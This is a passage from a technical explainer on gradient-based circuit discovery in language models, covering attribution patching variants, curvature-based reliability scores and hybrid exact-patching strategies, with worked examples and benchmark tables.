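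Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they compare the connections that lead into components already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score. Finally, they prune components with no incoming connections, since these only pass on corrupted values.

### A measure with no gradient at the starting point

The choice of loss can make every EAP score zero. One popular loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched network's output probabilities q are from the unpatched network's probabilities p:

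KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence works for any task because it doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers. But it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when the network is unpatched. At that point, its derivative with respect to the logit of each token i, qᵢ − pᵢ, is zero. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by the slopes of the earlier layers, so every connection gets a score of zero, however much the network uses it.

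Suppose patching a connection lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.6, and the rest goes to one other token. The divergence is then

0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

The first-order estimate is 0 × (−0.3) = 0. If the measure were the probability itself, its slope would be 1 and the estimate of −0.3 would be exact. The failure comes entirely from the measure, so it can occur without any unit in the network saturating. Adding the second-order term detects the effect but overestimates it, giving ½ × (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) × 0.3² = 0.5.

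### Five blends of two prompts

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, borrows the averaging of integrated gradients. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score with five steps is

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/5) · Σₖ ∂L/∂(input to v), with gradient k taken at e′ + (k/5)(e − e′), for k = 1 to 5

The network runs on each blended prompt as a whole, so five forward and backward passes give the gradients for all connections. The fifth blend is the clean prompt.

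KL divergence becomes usable again because its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt. If the blends raise the probability in the example from 0.6 to 0.9 in five equal steps, the five gradients give an estimate of 0.186, while the true value is 0.226. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends taking each gradient at the middle of its step, so that doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter. This requires no extra gradients and raises the estimate to 0.227.

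Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small.

| Task | Example prompt | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a bottle of milk to", after a clause that names Mary and John | No clear gain, both level off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | No clear gain, both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | Ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
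| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | Ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Far ahead |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | Far ahead |

In subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP gave a low score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first layer's MLP, which a faithful circuit needs. The other methods, including exact patching, scored it highly, so this was a false negative. EAP also selected many heads that received no input within the circuit. Pruning removed these heads, which left the circuits of 100 and 200 connections empty.

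On the indirect-object task, exact patching quickly passed 0.8, which suggests that the two gradient methods shared a weakness there. EAP-IG did better on this task with KL divergence as the loss. But exact scores do not guarantee the best circuit. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 connections, and neither version of exact patching came close. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that work against the correct answer, which would raise its score.

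EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of patching more accurately than EAP. Its ranking of all connections agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did, but its ranking of the top 50 or so agreed better, and the order of the thousands of irrelevant connections hardly matters for a circuit. A simpler method, averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

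Earlier studies had judged such methods by how many components of a known circuit they recovered. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the components in the manually found circuit had a faithfulness of 0% for indirect objects and 51% for greater-than. A circuit can evidently include nearly all the right heads and still lack a connection they need to have any effect.

EAP-IG did worse in a newer comparison with ACDC, an older method that patches connections one at a time and drops those that barely change the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on four of the larger models it tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to match ACDC. The comparison somewhat favours ACDC, because the size was taken from ACDC's circuits, but the gap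 is large.

### Bending the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that for one connection in the indirect object task, the gradients were close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path, so only the middle contributed. EAP-GP therefore adapts the path to the network. Starting from the clean activations, it repeatedly takes a step in the direction that most quickly brings the network's output closer to its corrupted output, then averages the gradients at the points it visited.

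The table gives faithfulness in per cent for circuits with about 2.5% of GPT-2 small's connections, or roughly 800.

| | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 57 | 62 | 80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76 | 85 | 96 |
| Gender bias | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Capital–country | 61 | 92 | 94 |
| Hypernymy | 46 | 56 | 67 |
| Greater-than | 96 | 99 | 99 |

EAP-GP gains most on the tasks where EAP-IG left room for improvement, but for indirect objects EAP-IG was slightly better in circuits with 1% of the connections (42.5 to 41.1). EAP-GP's advantage on that task also nearly vanished in GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million connections. The three methods scored 82, 81 and 83 in that model at a similar proportion of connections. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP took 232 seconds, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP. EAP's figure for subject–verb agreement is hard to reconcile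 with Hanna and colleagues' result, where circuits of this size failed completely, so the prompts or other details of the set-up must matter a good deal.

The explanation for the gain is less convincing than the measured gain. Including flat stretches does not make an integral wrong. Integrated gradients gave the right answer for the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x) because it averaged in the zeros from the flat half of the line. But flat stretches leave fewer of the five samples where the loss changes, and small gradients in those stretches can add noise, so avoiding them might improve the ranking.

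EAP-GP's scores also no longer add up to the change in loss. The method multiplies the total change in an activation by the unweighted average of the gradients, which equals the integral only if the activation changes at a constant rate. Consider the function x₁², which does not depend on a second feature x₂, and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along two sides of the square. If x₁ changes first, the gradient with respect to x₁ averages 1 on the first side and is 2 on the second, so the score is 1.5. If x₂ changes first, the score is 0.5. The true change is 1. Weighting each gradient by the step in x₁ at that point gives 1 on both paths, because the gradients on the side where x₁ is constant get zero weight.

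The path also isn't guaranteed to reach the corrupted activations, because each step has length 1 regardless of the distance to them and the rule is only designed to match the corrupted output. If the path stops elsewhere, even a correctly weighted sum gives the change in loss to the wrong point.

EAP-IG has a milder version of the first problem. Its path is straight for the token embeddings, but activations deeper in the network move along it at uneven rates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with a quantity called conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual step:

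conductance of a = Σₖ ∂M/∂a (at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

M is the task's metric. For example, if the output is a² + 0.8·b, where a = x², b = x and x goes from 0 to 1, patching a changes the output by 1 and patching b changes it by 0.8. EAP-IG's formula scores a at only ⅔, because the slope 2a averages ⅔ over the path, and scores b correctly at 0.8, so it wrongly ranks b above a. Conductance scores them correctly at 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such separate branches of a sum correctly and that EAP-IG's formula does not.

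With enough steps, conductance also restores the completeness check. If every route from input to output crosses a set of connections exactly once, the scores in that set add up to the full change in the metric. Adding up the scores of all 32,491 connections would count the same information again at each layer.

### Relevance patching

Another option is to change the backward pass and keep the path the same. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the same number of passes as attribution patching.

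RelP holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant, as GIM does, and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. GPT-2 uses GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the ratio is Φ(x). At x = −0.75, near GELU's minimum, the slope is about 0.001 but the ratio is 0.227. If patching moves x from there to 0, the output rises by 0.17, and RelP's estimate is exact. If patching moves x to 1, the output rises by 1.01. RelP's estimate is 0.40, which is still far too low, and the gradient's estimate is almost zero.

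Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects measured by activation patching, for four of their eight models. The value before the arrow is for attribution patching and the value after it is for RelP.

| | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
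|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 rises sharply, but a few very large effects can dominate a correlation. Attribution patching does especially badly on GPT-2 small's first MLP, which receives the connection that EAP missed in subject–verb agreement. Correcting the estimates for that one layer may account for much of the improvement. A correlation is also unaffected by overall scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large would give the same correlation.

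Accuracy improved less for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small it got slightly worse. RelP used no special rule for attention in these tests, so a saturated softmax still passes back a gradient near zero. On the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP was better everywhere but still far from accurate.

These tests scored components rather than connections. To find circuits, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Pythia-70M and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. On subject–verb agreement, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, with much less compute.

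### Different prompts, different circuits

The circuit a search returns also depends on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual indirect object prompts. Each connection's effect varied widely between prompts, so better gradients alone cannot make circuits stable. EAP and EAP-IG add estimation errors to this variation, and selecting a fixed number of top connections can turn small score differences into quite different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how similar the resulting circuits are.

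Wu and colleagues measured this agreement as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and ran the search on each, using four models and three tasks. Circuits from conductance agreed across prompt sets at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the extra stability did not come from repeatedly choosing the same irrelevant connections.

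Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Searches usually average signed scores over all prompts, so they can miss a connection whose positive scores in one template cancel its negative scores in another.

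Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible, because a task can have unlimited templates. That seems too pessimistic, since the evidence comes from small models, and the templates for a task fell into a few groups instead of each having its own circuit. But a circuit found from a mixture of templates may not accurately describe how the model handles any of them.

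Some of the variation probably reflects real differences in what the model computes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used EAP-IG with five steps and KL divergence to score the connections in Gemma-2-2B on addition problems. The scores for 64 combinations of digit lengths formed roughly five groups, and problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order doesn't change the sum.

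Faithfulness can vary sharply between prompts because its denominator, the difference between the network's clean and corrupted scores, can be small. If a circuit overshoots the network's clean score by 0.2, its faithfulness is 1.05 when that difference is 4, but 3 when the difference is 0.1. Wu and colleagues trace the most extreme values to prompts where the network shows little of the behaviour, and consider these values largely harmless.

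### Ranking heads without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposed Spectral Circuit Analysis, a method that ranks components without corrupted prompts. It takes 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It averages the gradient over the paraphrases of each example and then treats the attention heads of each layer as a block.

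The next step is a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the squared length of the 100 gradients. The method keeps enough directions to cover 95% of it. A head's share is the weight of its own entries in those directions, adjusted for its number of parameters, and its final score is

score = consistency of the block's gradients across examples × the head's share

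Suppose a block has three heads with one weight each, and its gradients on two examples are (3, 1, 0.2) and (3, −1, 0.2). One direction, almost entirely along the first head, covers 90% of the gradients' total squared length, so the method also keeps a second direction, along the second head. The heads' shares are about 1, 1 and 0.004. A signed average would give the second head zero because its gradients cancel. Ranking heads by how consistently their gradients point the same way would place the third head level with the first, even though its gradients are much smaller.

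Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 small by patching the heads in ranked order and tracking how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On the six tasks in their main comparison, the spectral ranking roughly matched or beat EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it was ahead within the first ten heads. On the indirect-object task, its top ten heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's, while ten heads chosen at random would include about two from the circuit. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, and ranking them by the gradients' consistency often matched chance or did worse. The useful information therefore seems to lie in how the gradients vary together across examples.

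The method reduces the influence of gradient size but does not remove it. Because the directions all have length 1, a layer with uniformly small gradients can still score highly. Within a layer, a head with much smaller gradients than its neighbours gets a small share, and a head with zero gradient on every example gets none. Paraphrases will not reveal a zero-gradient head if its effect appears only under a large change.

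It also ranks heads and MLP weight matrices rather than connections, so it cannot show which of the 32,491 connections carry the information. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and they present it as a complement to patching, for instance to choose which components to patch.

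## Testing for curvature before trusting a gradient

In GPT-2 small, attention head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) belongs to the known circuit for indirect object identification. Zhang and Wang measured the effect of patching each of the model's 144 heads on 50 prompts for this task, and L4H11 ranked 7th with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, less than a quarter of the true value, and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

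Zhang and Wang propose using second derivatives to flag such heads. A linear estimate goes wrong when the gradient changes between the original value and the patched one, and second derivatives measure how fast it starts to change.

### The second-order term

Let M(a) be the model's score as a function of one component's activation a, and suppose that patching changes the activation by δ. Attribution patching estimates the effect as ∇M(a)·δ. Taylor's theorem gives the error in terms of the Hessian at some unknown point along the way. Zhang and Wang use the Hessian H at the starting point instead, which they can compute, and put everything else into a remainder Φ:

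M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The remainder depends on how much the Hessian changes between a and a + δ:

Φ(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H]δ dt

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the bracket has size at most L₃·t·‖δ‖. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. The second-order term therefore makes up most of the error for small changes, but the remainder can be bigger for large changes.

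The reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate itself:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. At R = 1, adding the second-order term would either double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

For an activation of 768 numbers, the Hessian H has 589,824 entries, but computing the score requires only the product Hδ, which has 768. Software can compute this Hessian-vector product without building the full matrix. It runs one backward pass to get the gradient, takes the dot product of the gradient with the fixed vector δ, and runs a second backward pass to differentiate the result. For example, let M = a₁²·a₂ at the point (1, 2), with δ = (1, 1). The gradient is (2a₁a₂, a₁²), or (4, 1), so the linear estimate is 5. The dot product of the gradient with δ is 2a₁a₂ + a₁², and the gradient of that expression at (1, 2) is Hδ = (6,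 2). The dot product of Hδ with δ is 8, so the second-order term is half of that, 4, and the score is 4/5 = 0.8. The true change in M is 12 − 2 = 10, which is 1 more than the sum of the linear and second-order terms.

For L4H11, adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and moves the head up to 12th place. The score is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, far above Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.3. But the corrected estimate is still only about half of the true effect. The remaining error, 0.361, is larger than the second-order term, even though Zhang and Wang call that term the dominant part of the error. So the score is a good reason to check this head's effect directly, even after the correction.

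### Curvature at the neuron and curvature downstream

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, and not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence concerns neurons. If z is a neuron's input, f its activation function and F everything after it, the chain rule gives

M″(z) = F″(f(z))·f′(z)² + F′(f(z))·f″(z)

The first term is curvature from the rest of the network, and the second is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by the gradient F′ that reaches it. Zhang and Wang tried to predict the error from f″(z) alone. The full second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting with f″(z) gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

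This rules out f″(z) as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant. The local estimate leaves out the factor F′, which varies between neurons and which attribution patching already supplies. Their other measurements suggest that the curvature does matter. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, yet the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Most of the error for neurons therefore seems to arise in the activation function, and taking the gradient after it, as Kramár and colleagues did, removes that part without extra computation.

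The conclusion is more convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output before a linear projection, so there is no nonlinearity at the head, and any error must come from later layers.

### Accuracy across models

Attribution patching was fairly accurate for a typical head. The median error was between 4% and 8% in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, and one second-order correction reduced it to about 1%. The errors were larger for the heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error for the top five, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error for integrated gradients, run separately for each head with ten steps.

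| | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
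| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The linear estimate was already good for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task. One step of correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 model-task combinations that Zhang and Wang tested. The exception was indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where the correction more than doubled the error. The patch changes the activations so much there that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path.

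Their remedy is to split the change into K equal steps, s = δ/K, and recompute both derivatives at the start of each one:

estimate = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·s + ½ sᵀH(aₖ)s], with aₖ = a + k·s for k = 0 to K − 1

Each step has a remainder of at most L₃‖s‖³/6, so the bound on their sum is L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Five steps reduce the bound to a 25th. In Pythia-410M, three steps were enough to undo the damage, and going beyond ten brought little more. (Integrated Hessians, which uses the same derivatives to measure interactions, gives the second-order term only half the weight it needs here and left larger errors.)

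The factual tasks hardly improved, which is puzzling because integrated gradients along a single head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Yet in Gemma-2-2B they left an error of 40.6% against exact patching, and the five-step correction, which approximates the same integral differently, left 40.7%. If both methods have nearly converged, curvature does not explain the remaining error, which may come from a mismatch between the quantity they estimate and the one Zhang and Wang measured.

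Better estimates helped find circuits. In GPT-2, the five-step method identified 83% of the five most important heads for the greater-than task, compared with 70% for attribution patching. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, it beat both edge attribution patching and the integrated-gradients version of that method in five of six settings. The exception was indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, where integrated gradients scored 3.29 and the five-step method scored 2.15.

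The accuracy of a linear estimate also depends on the type of component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.87 between attribution patching and exact patching for attention outputs in six of their eight models, but never above 0.76 for the residual stream. Zhang and Wang report median errors above 40% for the residual stream in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. For features of a sparse autoencoder in two layers of GPT-2 small, however, the linear estimates had correlations of at least 0.9996.

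The accuracy of gradient-based estimates can also differ greatly between two models built for the same purpose. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, patched the activations of individual layers and measured the squared error of the predicted movement. The correlation between the effects estimated by attribution patching and the exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed a direction in the instruction, such as changing left to right, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 for four layers of π0.5, but exact patching gave strongly negative effects, as low as about −0.35.

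Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as the cause. The curvature of the squared error cannot explain the miss. A squared error curves upwards, so if the prediction responded linearly to the patch, the true change would be above the linear estimate. The true change was far below it, so the nonlinearity must be inside the network.

### The score as a warning

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see if it could pick out estimates with a relative error above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, and about 3% of those below the threshold. It is therefore fairly safe to check only the flagged estimates.

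The right threshold probably varies. In another test on the same model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10%. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the computation.

The saturated attention weight from an earlier section is a good test because its true effect is known. The weight is a sigmoid of the gap between two scores, and patching lowers the gap from 8 to −2. At 8, the slope is 0.000335 and the second derivative is −0.000335. The linear estimate is −0.0034 and the second-order term is ½ × (−0.000335) × 100 = −0.0168. Together they give −0.020, while the true change is −0.880. The correction makes the estimate six times larger, but it is still only about 2% of the true change. However, the score is 0.0168/0.0034, or about 5, which is a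 clear sign that the linear estimate is unreliable.

The warning does not show how large the true change is. If patching raised the gap from 8 to 18 instead, δ² would be the same and the score would again be 5. But the true change would be only +0.0003, so nobody would need to check that weight. The corrected estimate would also have the wrong sign, at −0.013.

Five steps of −2 work much better:

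| Gap at the start of the step | Slope | Contribution of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0003 | −0.001 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | −0.069 |
| 2 | 0.1050 | −0.370 |
| 0 | 0.2500 | −0.500 |

The total is −0.950, about 8% too large. The estimate improves because it samples the steep part of the curve. Five plain gradients, one at the middle of each step, give −0.892 with half as many backward passes, so second derivatives are not essential for this improvement.

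In a perfectly flat region, such as around x = 2 for the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so the score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is exactly zero. This flags the unit, but it also flags every component that the network does not use. The multi-step method finds the unit. With five steps from x = 2 to 0, the last two start below x = 1, where the slope is 1, and the estimate is −0.8 against a true change of −1.

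### What the correction costs

Correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching it exactly takes a single forward pass. Computing the score component by component therefore makes little sense, because exact patching requires less computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take 25 days of GPU time per task for Llama-3.1-8B, but that does not make the component-by-component score worth computing.

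The method could save time if one calculation served all the components. Zhang and Wang describe such a version, in which δ contains the changes to every component and each one takes its own part of the product Hδ. On Pythia-410M, this kind of correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But component i then receives

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ over j ≠ i of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

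Only the first term applies to patching component i alone, while the others describe what happens when it changes together with other components. If the metric is A·B and patching takes both activations from 1 to 0, the linear estimate for patching A alone is −1, which is exact. The joint product adds ½, giving an incorrect estimate of −½.

These interaction terms can be much larger than each head's own curvature. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found a median ratio of 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. Multiplying each component's change by +1 or −1 at random makes the interaction terms cancel on average, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of repetitions.

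They also timed the separate corrections on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons in one layer took about 19 seconds with a single step and about 169 seconds with five. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. The five-step correction was slower than the measurement it was meant to replace, even though it covered less than 2% of the neurons.

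### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses exact patching to correct the estimates for unpatched components. Its shared correction, described earlier, adds the median error of a small patched sample to all of those estimates. For example, if five estimates are too low by 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, their total absolute error is 1.0, and adding the median, 0.2, to each reduces the total to 0.4. If the errors were as often positive as negative, the median would be near zero and the correction would change little.

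With 256 measurements per layer, the method sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and measures eight neurons from each. It then measures the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates. This reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, depending on the task, compared with using the same time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of a layer.

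The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B. They express the net benefit as

total error saved = gain from the best common shift − loss from estimating that shift − error that the displaced checks would have removed

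The correction helps if the unmeasured errors mostly share a sign and are close in value, but it must help more than the checks it replaces. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster than checking at reaching an average error of 1%. On subject–verb agreement, checking 32 neurons met that target in about a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

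A second version uses measurements from earlier prompts. If attribution patching makes the same error on a head in every prompt, the average error on some prompts can be used to correct the head's estimated average effect on others. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts and tested the corrections on 100 new groups. On factual recall, the error in the estimated average effects fell by 75% in one Qwen model and 79% in the other, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Estimating the average effects directly from the same measurements was 6 to 15 times worse.

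On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned correction increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size needed. If an average is too low by 2, adding 3 leaves an error of 1, but adding 5 leaves an error of 3. Zhang and colleagues suspect that selection bias caused the increase, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates for those heads were large. Where the correction helped, they project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts for the benefit to outweigh the computation needed to learn it. For an analysis of 100 prompts, checking the largest estimates was better in every case.

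### An order of checks

Taken together, these results favour using gradients to plan exact measurements, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a measure that does not saturate. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits, because most patching effects add up linearly in logits. A log probability can saturate, and it can also miss that a patch has raised both the correct and the incorrect answer.

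2. Count the components. If there are few enough, patch them all and skip the estimates. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 forward passes per prompt pair are enough to put L4H11 in its proper place.

3. For a larger search, run attribution patching and then patch 32 to 64 components drawn from across the whole ranking. This shows if the estimates are any good for this model and task, which the two robot models suggest nobody should assume. If the errors mostly share a sign, the same sample supplies the correction for Guided-AP.

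4. Patch the components with the largest estimates, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. Add any that look suspicious for another reason, such as a high reliability score from a joint calculation or very different gradients at the two prompts. Patching a suspicious component is usually cheaper than correcting its estimate.

5. Look for misses among the rest without using gradients, by patching random subsets. A component in a flat region can have a small estimate and no warning sign at all, so steps 3 and 4 may both pass it over.

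6. Patch components together as well as separately. Even exact patching measures one component at a time, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, warn of interaction effects hidden in such measurements. To find backups, remove the components that the first search found and search again.
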